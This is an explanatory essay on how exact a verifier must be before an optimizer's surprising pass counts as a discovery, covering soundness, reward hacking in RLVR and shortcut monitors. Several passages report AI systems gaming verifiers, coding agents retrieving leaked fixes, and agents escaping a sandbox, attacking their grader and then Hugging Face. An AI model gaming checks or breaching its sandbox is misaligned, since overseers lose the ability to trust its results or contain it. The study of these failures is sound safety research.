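# How exact a verifier must be before an optimizer's surprising result counts as a discovery

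## What verifiers accept, and what a surprising pass is worth

A verifier is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed answer, program, proof or move. Verifiers do much of the quality control in mathematics, software and artificial intelligence. A proof checker checks each step of a formal proof, a test suite runs a program on prepared inputs, and a reward model (a neural network trained on human preferences) scores a chatbot's replies. The proposals usually come from an optimizer, which is any process that searches for what the verifier accepts or scores highly. Examples include evolutionary search, reinforcement learning (in which training strengthens whatever earned a reward), and a group of researchers who keep adjusting their system until it climbs a leaderboard.

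Sometimes an optimizer produces an unexpected result that the verifier passes. The result may be something new, like the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which commentators at first took for a mistake. It may also be an exploit, an output that passes because of a flaw in the verifier rather than because it is correct. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent turned one bug in the proof checker Lean into two separate derivations of a contradiction. The presumption, meaning what one should believe about such a result before examining it, depends on how often the verifier errs, in which direction, and how hard something has searched for its errors.

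### The terms, with a coin slot

The coin slot of a vending machine is a very simple verifier. It measures a coin's weight and width, then accepts or returns it. A customer who tries a pocketful of foreign coins and next time brings more of the kinds that worked is an optimizer. The number of coins tried is a fair measure of optimization pressure, which is how hard the optimizer has selected for acceptance.

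Soundness is the property that whatever the verifier accepts is really correct for the claim it checks: a sound slot keeps only genuine coins. Completeness is the property that the verifier accepts whatever is really correct: a complete slot keeps every genuine coin, however worn. A foreign coin of the right weight and width that buys a drink is a false acceptance. A scuffed but genuine coin in the return tray is a false rejection. (Much of the literature writes "false positive" and "false negative".)

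Some false acceptances do far more damage than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on the verdicts of an automatic checker. The survey singles out errors that a model can trigger often enough for training to reinforce them. Such an error is a reachable false acceptance. For example, customers can empty a vending machine that accepts a common foreign coin, while the owner loses only one drink to a commemorative medal that happens to have the right weight.

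The trusted base is all the code, hardware and assumptions that must be right for an acceptance to show that the claim is true. For the coin slot, these are the sensors, the manufacturer's table of weights and widths, and the assumption that no other country mints a coin of the same size. If that assumption is false, the slot can measure weight and width correctly and still accept a foreign coin, which is why the definition of soundness includes the words "for the claim it checks". Similarly, a proof checker's kernel, the small core program that checks every step, establishes that a proof proves a formal statement, but Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, point out that it cannot settle whether the formal statement faithfully renders the informal claim. Kang and Kim list four conditions for a machine-checked proof of a program's safety to guarantee a safe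 system: the checker is sound, the underlying theory is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model matches the system that actually runs.

### Seven kinds of verifier

Three of the verifiers below need defining. An equivalence solver is a program that decides whether two formulas, circuits or programs agree on every possible input. A sampled benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with an answer key, that stands in for a much larger population of questions. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to grade something.

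| Verifier | What an acceptance supports | Where false acceptances come from | Where false rejections come from | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers | This formal statement follows from these axioms and definitions | Kernel bugs; an inconsistent theory; a formal statement that differs from the intended claim | Truths that nobody has proved, or that have no proof in the theory; correct arguments that nobody has formalised | Kernel, hardware, axioms, definitions |
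| Game rules | These moves are legal and this side won this game | Bugs in the rules program; a win over a weak opponent that passes for good play | Good moves in a game that the player lost for other reasons | Rules and scoring code; the choice of opponent |
| Equivalence solvers | The two objects agree on every input that the model covers | Solver bugs; a model that leaves out memory, timing or long loops | Time limits and "unknown" verdicts on pairs that do agree | Solver, translation into logic, model of the machine |
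| Software tests | The program gave the expected output on these inputs | Faults on inputs outside the suite; programs with access to the tests | Tests that demand one format or one method; wrong expected outputs | Test code, expected outputs, the barrier between program and tests |
| Sampled benchmarks | The system scored this much on these questions | Questions that leaked into training data; repeated tuning to the same set; luck | Samples too small to reveal a real gain; errors in the answer key | Answer key, sampling method, secrecy, a limit on tries |
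| Reward models | The output resembles outputs that raters preferred | Surface traits that go along with preference; outputs unlike the training data | Good outputs of a kind that raters seldom saw | Raters, training data, how the model generalises |
| Language-model judges | This model, with this prompt, graded the output as correct | Bias towards position, length or the judge's own writing; phrases that trigger approval; questions too hard for the judge | Correct answers in an unfamiliar form or beyond the judge's competence | The judge's weights and prompt |

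Ding and colleagues rank a comparable list in eight tiers by soundness and resistance to gaming, with proof assistants at the top and a model's own judgment at the bottom. They grade individual checks rather than whole systems. For an astronomy agent, for example, follow-up observations test its choice of what to observe, but nothing in the loop tests its reading of a spectrum. The ranking is a good guide to how far one can rely on an acceptance, but a second axis is needed to show what a rejection is worth.

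A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound, and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete, but both are useless. When correct proposals are rare, accuracy alone does not separate useless verifiers from good ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) makes this point about scientific discovery, where valid solutions are so scarce that a verifier can score high accuracy by rejecting everything.

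Proof checkers very rarely accept an invalid proof, and they accept every valid proof written in their language. But they cannot accept a truth that nobody has proved, and some truths have no proof in a given theory. Kang and Kim prove a sharper version of this limit for any program that proposes candidate proofs to a checker, with a computable limit on the number of attempts. Any proof the combination reports is correct, but it gives up on infinitely many provable statements, however good the proposer is. This matters little in mathematics, because nobody treats a failed search as a refutation.

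Software tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. A correct program will pass nearly any sensible test suite, but so will a wrong program whose fault lies on an input the suite never tries. As Ding and colleagues note, a passed test establishes the program's behaviour only on that input. The answer checkers that many RLVR projects use tend instead to reject right answers. They compare the text of a final answer with a reference by fixed rules, so a naive checker rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics at least 99% of the answers rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers accept on average only 86% to 93% of the right answers, and only 35% to 58% of them on general-science questions. These are only tendencies, since the same survey finds that test suites written by a language model mostly err by rejecting correct programs.

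### Average error and worst-case error

When an engineer calls a verifier 99% sound, the figure usually comes from a sample of outputs that experts labeled, with a count of how many wrong ones the verifier passed. This is average-case soundness, and it depends on both the verifier and the source of the outputs.

Cryptographers and complexity theorists hold verifiers to a stronger standard. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) describe a prover with unlimited computing power that tries to convince a verifier with a modest amount. Completeness requires the verifier to accept a true statement with overwhelming probability when the prover follows the protocol. Soundness requires that no prover can make the verifier accept a false statement with more than negligible probability. "Negligible" means that, for every fixed k, the probability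 is below 1/n^k for statements of length n once n is large enough. The verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses.

One of their examples shows how such a guarantee is possible. For a large number x, call a number a square remainder if it is what remains when a perfect square is divided by x. The prover claims that a certain number y is not a square remainder. The verifier secretly tosses a coin, say twenty times, and after each toss sends the prover either a random square remainder or y times a random square remainder, depending on the result. If the claim is true, these two sorts of number differ, and a powerful enough prover can name every toss. If the claim is false, y is itself a square remainder, so both sorts have the same distribution and the numbers contain no information about the coin. The prover can then only guess, however clever it is, and its chance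 of guessing all twenty tosses is about one in a million.

Guarantees of this sort are available for some practical tasks. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) builds six families of tasks for language-model agents with a worst-case false-acceptance rate below 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend the idea to a person who reviews a language model's claim. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements to be free of conflicts. If the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with a probability of at least 1 in 20, whatever the model argues. A faulty schedule passes 90 independent checks of this kind less than 1% of the time.

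Zhang and colleagues stress that every extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the organiser raises a false alarm on one check in a hundred and rejects the schedule at the first alarm, a faultless schedule passes all ninety checks only about 40% of the time.

Repetition helps here because each check uses fresh randomness. It may not help with a language-model judge, because its verdicts on the same answer are not independent. If a judge approves a wrong answer six times in ten, a majority vote over eleven calls will approve it about three times in four. In general, majority voting hurts when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, a condition derived in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026).

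The two kinds of soundness differ most for deterministic verifiers, which always give the same verdict on the same input. Their worst-case error is 0% if no wrong output passes and 100% if even one does. A checker that passes 0.1% of the wrong answers in an engineer's sample therefore has a worst-case error of 100%, because it passes those same answers every time.

An optimizer pushes a verifier from the average case towards the worst. Before the customer with the foreign coins arrives, the slot's error rate is the share of strange coins that happen to fit. After a week of trial and error, nearly every coin this customer inserts is a foreign one that fits, though the slot is the same. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for RLVR verifiers come from a fixed set of outputs, whereas in training the outputs shift as the model learns from the verifier's verdicts. *No Free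 Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes a similar weakness: a detector's statistically certified failure rate holds for a frozen control policy but weakens once the policy trains against the detector. The shift can be quick. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a search received the verdicts of deliberately flawed checkers, and after one round every candidate was an apparent exploit, up from about half for the mathematics and code checkers.

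Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, build this distinction into their definition of a good verifier, which must be sound, take little compute to run, and be robust under optimization. They argue that only proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games now meet all three requirements. I would include execution with a reservation, since it is exact about the inputs that somebody runs but doesn't check the rest.

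However, few actual optimizers come close to the theory's all-powerful prover. A language model in training can learn only from outputs that it sometimes samples, and a researcher who tunes to a leaderboard gets a limited number of submissions. For them, the error rate that matters is the rate among outputs that the particular optimizer can reach. It lies between the average and the worst case, and nobody can determine it from the verifier alone.

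### The odds behind a surprising pass

Some arithmetic shows how small this rate has to be. Let g be the share of the optimizer's proposals that are correct. Let c be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct proposal, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Among all proposals, a share gc is correct and passes, and a share (1 − g)f is wrong and passes. The chance that an accepted output is correct is therefore

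gc / (gc + (1 − g)f).

The probability that a passing result is a discovery equals one half when gc = (1 − g)f. For hard tasks g is tiny, so 1 − g is almost 1, and a pass is more likely to be an exploit or an error than a discovery once f exceeds roughly gc.

Suppose a verifier checks a million proposals and never rejects a correct one (c = 1). If 1% of the proposals are correct (g) and the verifier accepts 1% of the wrong ones (f), then 10,000 correct proposals and 9,900 wrong ones pass, so a passing proposal has about a 50% chance of being correct. On a task a hundred times harder, where g is 0.01%, the same verifier passes 100 correct proposals and nearly 10,000 wrong ones, and the chance falls to about 1%. To bring it back to 50%, f has to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01%. If f falls another hundredfold, to 0.0001%, only about one wrong proposal passes along with the 100 correct ones, and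 the chance rises to about 99%.

The formula depends on c and f only through their ratio, so halving c does as much harm as doubling f. In practice, c seldom falls below a third or so, while f can range over many orders of magnitude. Cutting c from 1 to 0.35 in the last example lowers the value of a pass only from 99% to 97%. When f rises to equal c, a pass carries no information and is worth exactly g. Language-model judges approach this state on questions near the limit of their own ability. *Trust but Verify* (2026) found that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the gap in accuracy between the answers its judge accepted and those it rejected collapsed.

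Drawing more samples from the same source does not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) observes that if one keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is correct converges to the verifier's precision. That precision is the quantity in the formula. With g at 0.01% and f at 1%, a thousand samples will almost certainly produce something that passes, but the chance that it is correct is still about 1%.

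The amount of searching does give some information about g, though. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, apply the same formula, with c set to 1, to answers that pass only once in N attempts. The share of these answers that are wrong is then f(N − 1)/(1 − f). With f at 1%, an answer that passes once in 16 attempts is wrong about 15% of the time, and one that passes once in 50 is wrong about half the time. At one pass in 100 attempts, false acceptances alone account for every pass. The error rate also rose with the number of attempts when experts regraded answers to mathematics problems that an automatic verifier had passed. They judged 28% wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. The paper emphasises lucky guesses, in which a broken argument ends in the right final answer, so whether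 some of these passes count as errors depends on whether the claim concerns the answer or the reasoning. When two language models did the regrading, they judged only 24% and 13% wrong in the group that had needed five to eight attempts.

That discrepancy shows how hard it is to measure f from the verifier's own records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that those records can be useless for estimating f. If every correct answer the verifier accepted were instead an exploit, and every accepted exploit were correct, the verifier's verdicts would be the same. Any monitor that learns only from those verdicts must make the same prediction in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. A rising acceptance rate is therefore no evidence about the share of accepted answers that are correct. Estimating f requires a stronger check on at least some of the outputs.

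Harder tasks therefore need more exact verifiers. For a pass to be 99% likely to be genuine, f must stay below roughly a hundredth of gc, so it must shrink in proportion to g as the problems get harder. *NOVA* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI systems that generate and check new knowledge in a loop. In its deliberately simplified model, more computation per candidate reduces false acceptances, and the best amount of computation grows as genuine discoveries become rarer.

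How much of this burden falls on the verifier depends on what happens to the candidates it accepts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* assumes that human experts will read them, so it caps false rejections first and only then tries to filter out wrong candidates. It uses this order because a false rejection may lose the only valid solution, while a false acceptance takes up some of an expert's time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) has the opposite priority because it considers systems that draw many candidates and pick among them automatically. In that setting, a verifier can miss some correct answers as long as its acceptances are reliable.

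These examples treat the false acceptance rate f as fixed, but an optimizer changes it. Suppose engineers measure f at 0.0001% on a sample of ordinary wrong answers, and one proposal in ten thousand is correct. A surprising pass is then about 99% likely to be correct. If the search later finds a wrong answer that the verifier accepts and learns to produce it in just 1% of its attempts, a pass from the same verifier on the same task is only about 1% likely to be correct.

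## The case that a sound verifier turns surprise into discovery

If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, f is zero and the chance that an accepted output is correct is gc/gc, or 1, however rare correct proposals are and however long the optimizer has searched. For example, if someone claims that 8,633 is not prime and offers 89 × 97 as evidence, anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying the two numbers, whether the person found them by algebra or by guessing. On this view, a wild guess, an evolved program and a proof written by a language model are equally good once a sound verifier accepts them, and a surprising one is a discovery.

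### One case or every case

Kang and Kim work out which claims a verifier can settle in this way. They start from a check that always finishes: given a problem and a candidate answer, a program returns yes or no after finitely many steps. In mathematics the problem is a statement to prove, and the candidate is a proof script. In security the problem is a program, and the candidate is an input together with a number of steps to run. The check is whether that run breaks a stated safety rule. (Kang and Kim call an input that does so an exploit, in the security engineer's sense of a successful attack.)

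"This statement has a proof" is a claim that some candidate passes the check. Logicians call it a Σ₁ claim, and one passing candidate, called a witness, is enough to establish it. "No attack on this program succeeds" is a claim about every candidate, which logicians call a Π₁ claim. Testing a million harmless inputs doesn't establish it, because the next input may be a successful attack.

Alan Turing's 1936 theorem implies that this gap cannot be closed in general, because no method can certify every program that runs forever as one that does. A record of a program's run can prove that the program stops, but no such record can prove that it never will, since after any number of steps it might still stop at the next one.

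Kang and Kim use the theorem to compare two events of 2026. In July, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment, or sandbox, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published about 720 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model that had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, many with proofs for Lean to check. In both cases, a model proposed candidates, a mechanical check tested each one, and the system kept those that passed. The candidates that passed in October were proofs of claims people wanted to be true, while those that passed in July were working attacks, which showed that the sandbox could be breached, as its builders had wanted to prevent. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but each test it passed showed only that one attack failed, and safety required every attack to fail.

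A real computer has finite memory but too many possible states for a tester to go through. A machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, or about 10³⁰ for just 100 bits. Kang and Kim conclude that the useful question is whether a single instance settles the claim, however many instances there are.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, that no single step can destroy, and that rules out the forbidden event. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 2 whenever a user presses a button will never show 7, because it always shows an even number. Because the proof is finite, a proof checker can check it like any other witness once someone has found it.

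### Why the source of a candidate drops out

Kang and Kim's central result, which they call Proposer Independence, concerns a loop that checks candidates one by one. The loop answers "yes" at the first success and "no" if it runs out of attempts. The proposer is whatever supplies the candidates, such as a language model or an evolutionary search.

The loop answers "yes" only when a candidate has passed the verifier, so that answer is always correct, but it wrongly answers "no" to infinitely many solvable problems. Suppose instead that a loop gave up wrongly on only twelve provable statements. Its owner could program it to answer "yes" to those twelve. The amended loop would then sort every statement correctly into provable and unprovable. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The same reasoning excludes any other finite number.

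The proof assumes only that a program can compute the proposer's suggestions. It therefore applies both to a proposer that lists every possible script in order of length and to a model trained on every proof ever written. Removing the budget does not help much. If the proposer eventually reaches every possible candidate, the loop finds an answer whenever one exists, but it runs forever when none does. While the loop is still running, an observer cannot tell whether it will ever succeed.

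A better proposer generates correct candidates sooner, so the loop solves more problems within a given budget, but it does not change what the verifier can decide. As Kang and Kim put it, "The statistical proposer may be as wrong as it likes", because the verifier decides each case.

It is a theorem that the loop's "no" is unreliable, but the reliability of its "yes" is closer to a definition, because the loop is assumed to apply the check exactly. Proposer Independence therefore shows what follows from a sound check, but not whether any particular verifier is sound. It also doesn't measure how often a "no" is wrong in practice. The infinitely many wrong "no" answers might be rare among the problems people care to ask about.

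### Who holds the view

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions, is built on this argument. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) paired a language model that writes short programs with an evaluator that runs and scores them, which they write "guards against confabulations and incorrect ideas". The system shows its best programs to the model again and asks for better ones, over about a million samples. In the lecture slides *FunSearch*, Omar Fawzi (2026), one of the designers, writes of the language model that "we do not trust it" and lists "Trusted & fast verification" as the other half of the design.

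FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. There are 6,561 strings of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these strings in which no three lie on a line, meaning that no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The largest known cap set had 496 strings until FunSearch found one with 512. A computer can check this result without the language model by taking each of the 130,816 pairs in the collection, working out the one string that would complete a line, and confirming that it is absent.

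The design also limits the errors the model can make. The evolved program only ranks the strings, and a fixed procedure then goes down the ranking and adds each string that does not complete a line. Any ranking therefore gives a valid cap set, and the worst a bad program can do is produce a small one.

The model might have memorised a correct result. Romera-Paredes and colleagues guard against this by working on open problems, since a collection larger than any on record is unlikely to come from the training data.

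The argument fits FunSearch's other main application less well. There, FunSearch evolved rules for packing items into bins as the items arrive, and scored each rule on a set of sample instances. Those scores are exact, but the claim that a rule packs better than the standard ones also covers untested instances.

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the idea into a forecast. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* he observes that many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. A task counts as verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

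- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- The checker can handle many solutions at once.
- The verdict tracks the solution's quality closely.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, Google's extension of FunSearch. He describes AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check. It works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1. Machine-learning researchers normally worry that a system has only fitted its training questions. Wei points out that this worry disappears for a single open problem, because the training question is the one people want answered.

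Verifier's law is about how easily training succeeds, and it requires only that verdicts track quality closely, which is a weaker condition than soundness. It predicts where surprising passes will turn up but doesn't guarantee that they are genuine. Wei also writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can confirm in a few minutes of clicking that photos load and messages arrive, but a site that works properly must also handle every other input, including hostile ones.

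Writers on RLVR often claim that a model cannot cheat a verifiable reward. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, argue that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task. Their reason is that "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, warn that training against a fixed reward model eventually leads to reward hacking, so they keep updating theirs with the verdicts of an outcome verifier, which they treat as ground truth. They also call exact matching against a reference answer unhackable, as Gupta and Joshi note. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also assumes that "In mathematics and code the verifier is exact." *The Hitchhiker's Guide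 to Agentic AI* (2026) more cautiously says that rule-based rewards reduce hacking substantially, but that models can still exploit format tricks and edge cases or memorise the tests.

The cautious version is better supported. A compiler is hard to trick, but it checks only that a program is well formed, and training on code usually rewards programs for passing tests. Srivastava and Aggarwal concede that a model will exploit the gaps in a test suite that is not exhaustive. Checking for an exact match leaves a different gap, because it checks only the answer, not the reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested this on decisions under written policies, where a program could check both the decision and the reason for it. A verifier that checked only the decision did no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, with an error rate of 50.4%.

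Reddy M and Karmakar say that only proof kernels, program execution and game rules stay reliable under optimization, and that a proof checker "cannot be flattered". In one of their experiments they hid a short program built from six arithmetic operations, drew candidate programs, and kept the one that a verifier scored highest. One verifier ran each candidate on eight inputs and counted the correct outputs. With this verifier, the average quality of the chosen program rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. With a learned scorer that looked only at surface features of the code, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10. The comparison favours the exact verifier because the experiment defined quality as the share of correct outputs on those same eight inputs. It shows how well search works when the verifier measures exactly what the searcher wants, but it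 doesn't show that running a program always gives such a measure.

### What the argument takes for granted

The guarantee applies to the verifier as defined, but people use the verifier as implemented. Kang and Kim point out that "this checker accepts only valid proofs" is a claim about every script anyone might submit. A long record of correct verdicts therefore cannot prove it, and in 2026 AI systems helped find bugs in Lean's own kernel. Simpler verifiers also depart from their definitions. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers, which found that one set of comparison rules accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a checker using an outdated policy with one rule missing misjudged about a tenth of 124,416 cases.

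Proposer Independence also assumes that the proposer can only submit candidates. An AI agent that can reach the computer running its grader may be able to do more, and Kang and Kim note that the July agents attacked the grader before anything else.

Defenders of the view have a good reply, at least for proofs and constructions, because a witness can be checked again without the verifier that accepted it. If a kernel has a bug, anyone can run the old proofs through the repaired kernel or a second, independent checker. The remaining assumptions are few, and every proof shares them. One is that the underlying theory is consistent. Suppose the theory proved that no input breaks a certain program, and some input did. The theory could then prove that too, by following the program's run step by step, so it would contradict itself. For claims of this form, anything a sound checker accepts is therefore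 true as long as the theory is consistent. Kang and Kim regard this as a good exchange, because one assumption that logicians have studied for a century replaces a new, untested one for each program.

Even a flawless checker verifies only the claim it is given, which may be weaker than the one people wanted or, as with a misstated theorem, different from it. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, calls the slide from a supported claim to a stronger, unsupported one "claim drift". Li holds that when a system searches for algorithms or proofs, an acceptance supports the claim that the candidate meets the stated constraints, but not automatically any broader scientific claim. AlphaEvolve's most publicised result, for example, is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Davis (2025), in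 *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, points out that the method uses complex numbers, and that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. The count of 48 is right, but if Davis reads the method correctly, using it on matrices of real numbers would take between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications, more than Strassen's 49.

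## The case that enough optimization defeats any fixed verifier

The argument for sound verifiers requires a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. Critics reply that nobody has one for most of the claims people care about, and that an optimizer will sooner or later find whatever errors remain. In their view, whether a surprising pass is a discovery or an exploit depends mainly on how hard the optimizer has searched, and the kind of verifier only affects how long it takes to find an exploit. This is a form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

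*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes this argument for coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software to complete a task. An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible output. The paper concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", so engineers must keep rebuilding the verifier as the model improves, because every verifier only approximates what the user wants. A good verifier has to be practical to run throughout training, reflect most of what the user wants, and withstand a model that is learning to exploit it. Most existing verifiers meet two of these requirements. Tests are practical to run and fairly hard to exploit but check only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges check more, but stronger models can exploit them. Human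 experts are too slow.

### Four verifiers for coding agents

For bug fixes, the team rewarded an agent when its change to a program passed the program's tests. The tasks came from GitHub, and the team removed the later history that might reveal the real fix. Agents still retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of attempts, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and lowers the reward for such shortcuts. As training went on, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts, which the team added to the monitor's list.

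On three benchmarks, the agent trained without the monitor passed the tests 69% of the time on average, but 29 of those 69 points came from shortcuts, leaving 40% clean passes. Training with the monitor lowered the pass rate to 61% but nearly eliminated shortcuts, which raised the clean pass rate to 61%. In the run without the monitor, clean passes fell sharply late in training while the raw pass rate stayed high. This is the paper's best evidence that a fixed verifier fails under training. But the same monitor both shaped the training and decided which passes were clean, so any pass that used a shortcut it missed would count as clean.

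In the second experiment, the model wrote web pages. Judges that looked only at a page's code and screenshots scored longer code higher, and the model learned to write more and more of it. The team replaced these judges with one that opens the page in a browser, clicks through it and scores what happens. Training against the new judge improved scores on unseen tasks, and code length stayed stable. When the team used this judge to pick the best of four attempts as training examples, the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

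In the third experiment, the verifier was the user. The team collected 125,528 sessions in which Alibaba engineers worked with a coding assistant, and a language model labeled each user reply as approval, rejection or neither. After the first request, 3.5% of replies showed approval and 20% showed rejection. Training the model towards the approved stretches of work and away from the rejected ones raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix, from 54.2% to 59.8%. The team chose not to train a reward model on this feedback because it expected the policy to exploit one. That worry is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

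The fourth verifier was an agent that grades whole software projects. It turns the written specification into a checklist, runs the code and gives a score. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some repaired the project's bugs before grading it. With better instructions, the agent picked the same best project as a hidden test suite in 67% of cases, up from 58%, but even more detailed instructions lowered this to 60%. A model trained on 9,139 projects that the agent had approved scored 23.5 on a benchmark, against 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of random projects. A model trained on all 19,050 projects, without any grading, scored highest, at 24.8.

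These results show that better verifiers produce better models, and in the first two experiments a fixed verifier failed under training. But the team never kept a repaired verifier fixed and trained against it until it failed too, so the claim about every fixed reward rests on a general argument. The team cites Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result about programs that run forever. The theorem rules out a program verifier that is both sound and complete, but it allows a sound one that rejects some correct programs.

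### How training multiplies a false acceptance

The general argument starts with how reinforcement learning changes a policy. Trainers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the usual objective as

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the sum of π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over all outputs y. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart.

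If the reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, the best policy multiplies the probability of every accepted output by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Every accepted output gets the same factor because they all earn the same reward. Favouring one over another would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

Suppose that 1% of the starting model's outputs are correct, 0.1% are false acceptances, and the factor for accepted outputs is 1,000. The weights are then 10 for correct outputs, 1 for false acceptances and 0.989 for rejected outputs, or about 12 in total. After rescaling, 83% of outputs are correct and 8% are false acceptances. On a harder task, only 0.001% of the starting outputs might be correct, with the same false acceptance rate and factor. The weights are then 0.01, 1 and about 1, so about 0.5% of outputs are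 correct and 50% are false acceptances.

| | Correct | Exploits | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, before training | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| Easier task, after training | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| Harder task, before training | 0.001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Harder task, after training | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |

An engineer who read 500 outputs before training would have a 61% chance of seeing no exploit at all.

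Training doesn't change the ratio of correct outputs to exploits, which stays at 10 to 1 on the easier task and 1 to 100 on the harder one. Raising the factor to a million only removes most of the remaining rejected outputs. In this idealised setting, optimization makes existing false acceptances common, but the task's difficulty and the verifier's error rate determine whether they outnumber correct outputs. So optimization pressure alone can't determine whether a result is a discovery or an exploit, at least when the verifier only accepts or rejects.

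### One trick for many tasks

Real training departs from this ideal because a model uses the same weights for every task. A habit of looking up published fixes can pass the tests for hundreds of bugs, and each time it earns a reward on one task, training makes it more likely on the others. Real programming skill also carries over between tasks, so the effect depends on whether the habit or the skill spreads faster.

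*Verifier Errors in RLVR* makes this exact for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer. For each group of outputs there is a direction in which to change the weights that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Let h be this direction for exploits, t for correct outputs and r for rejected ones, and let q be the share of exploits among accepted outputs. Then q grows exactly when

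(h − t) · (t − r) + q|h − t|² > 0.

The first term is positive when a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because exploits contribute to the training signal in proportion to how often they occur. Exploits can therefore spread faster as they become more common, although the directions also change during training, which may stop this.

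In a simple model with one task and three possible responses, each with its own adjustable weight, training without a penalty raises the ratio of exploits to correct answers whenever exploits are the more common of the two at the start.

The share of all outputs that are correct is p(1 − q), where p is the share that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose p rises from 50% to 60%. If q rises from 20% to 30%, the correct share still rises, from 40% to 42%. If q rises to 40% instead, the correct share falls to 36%, even though the reward rises by the same amount. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever p times the rate at which q rises exceeds (1 − q) times the rate at which p rises. The first product is the correctness lost as exploits displace correct answers, and the second is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

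Simulations of simple policies followed this pattern. When exploits initially made up 10% of the accepted outputs, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The paper also reports a test in which a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace the digits of a number according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% wrong answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

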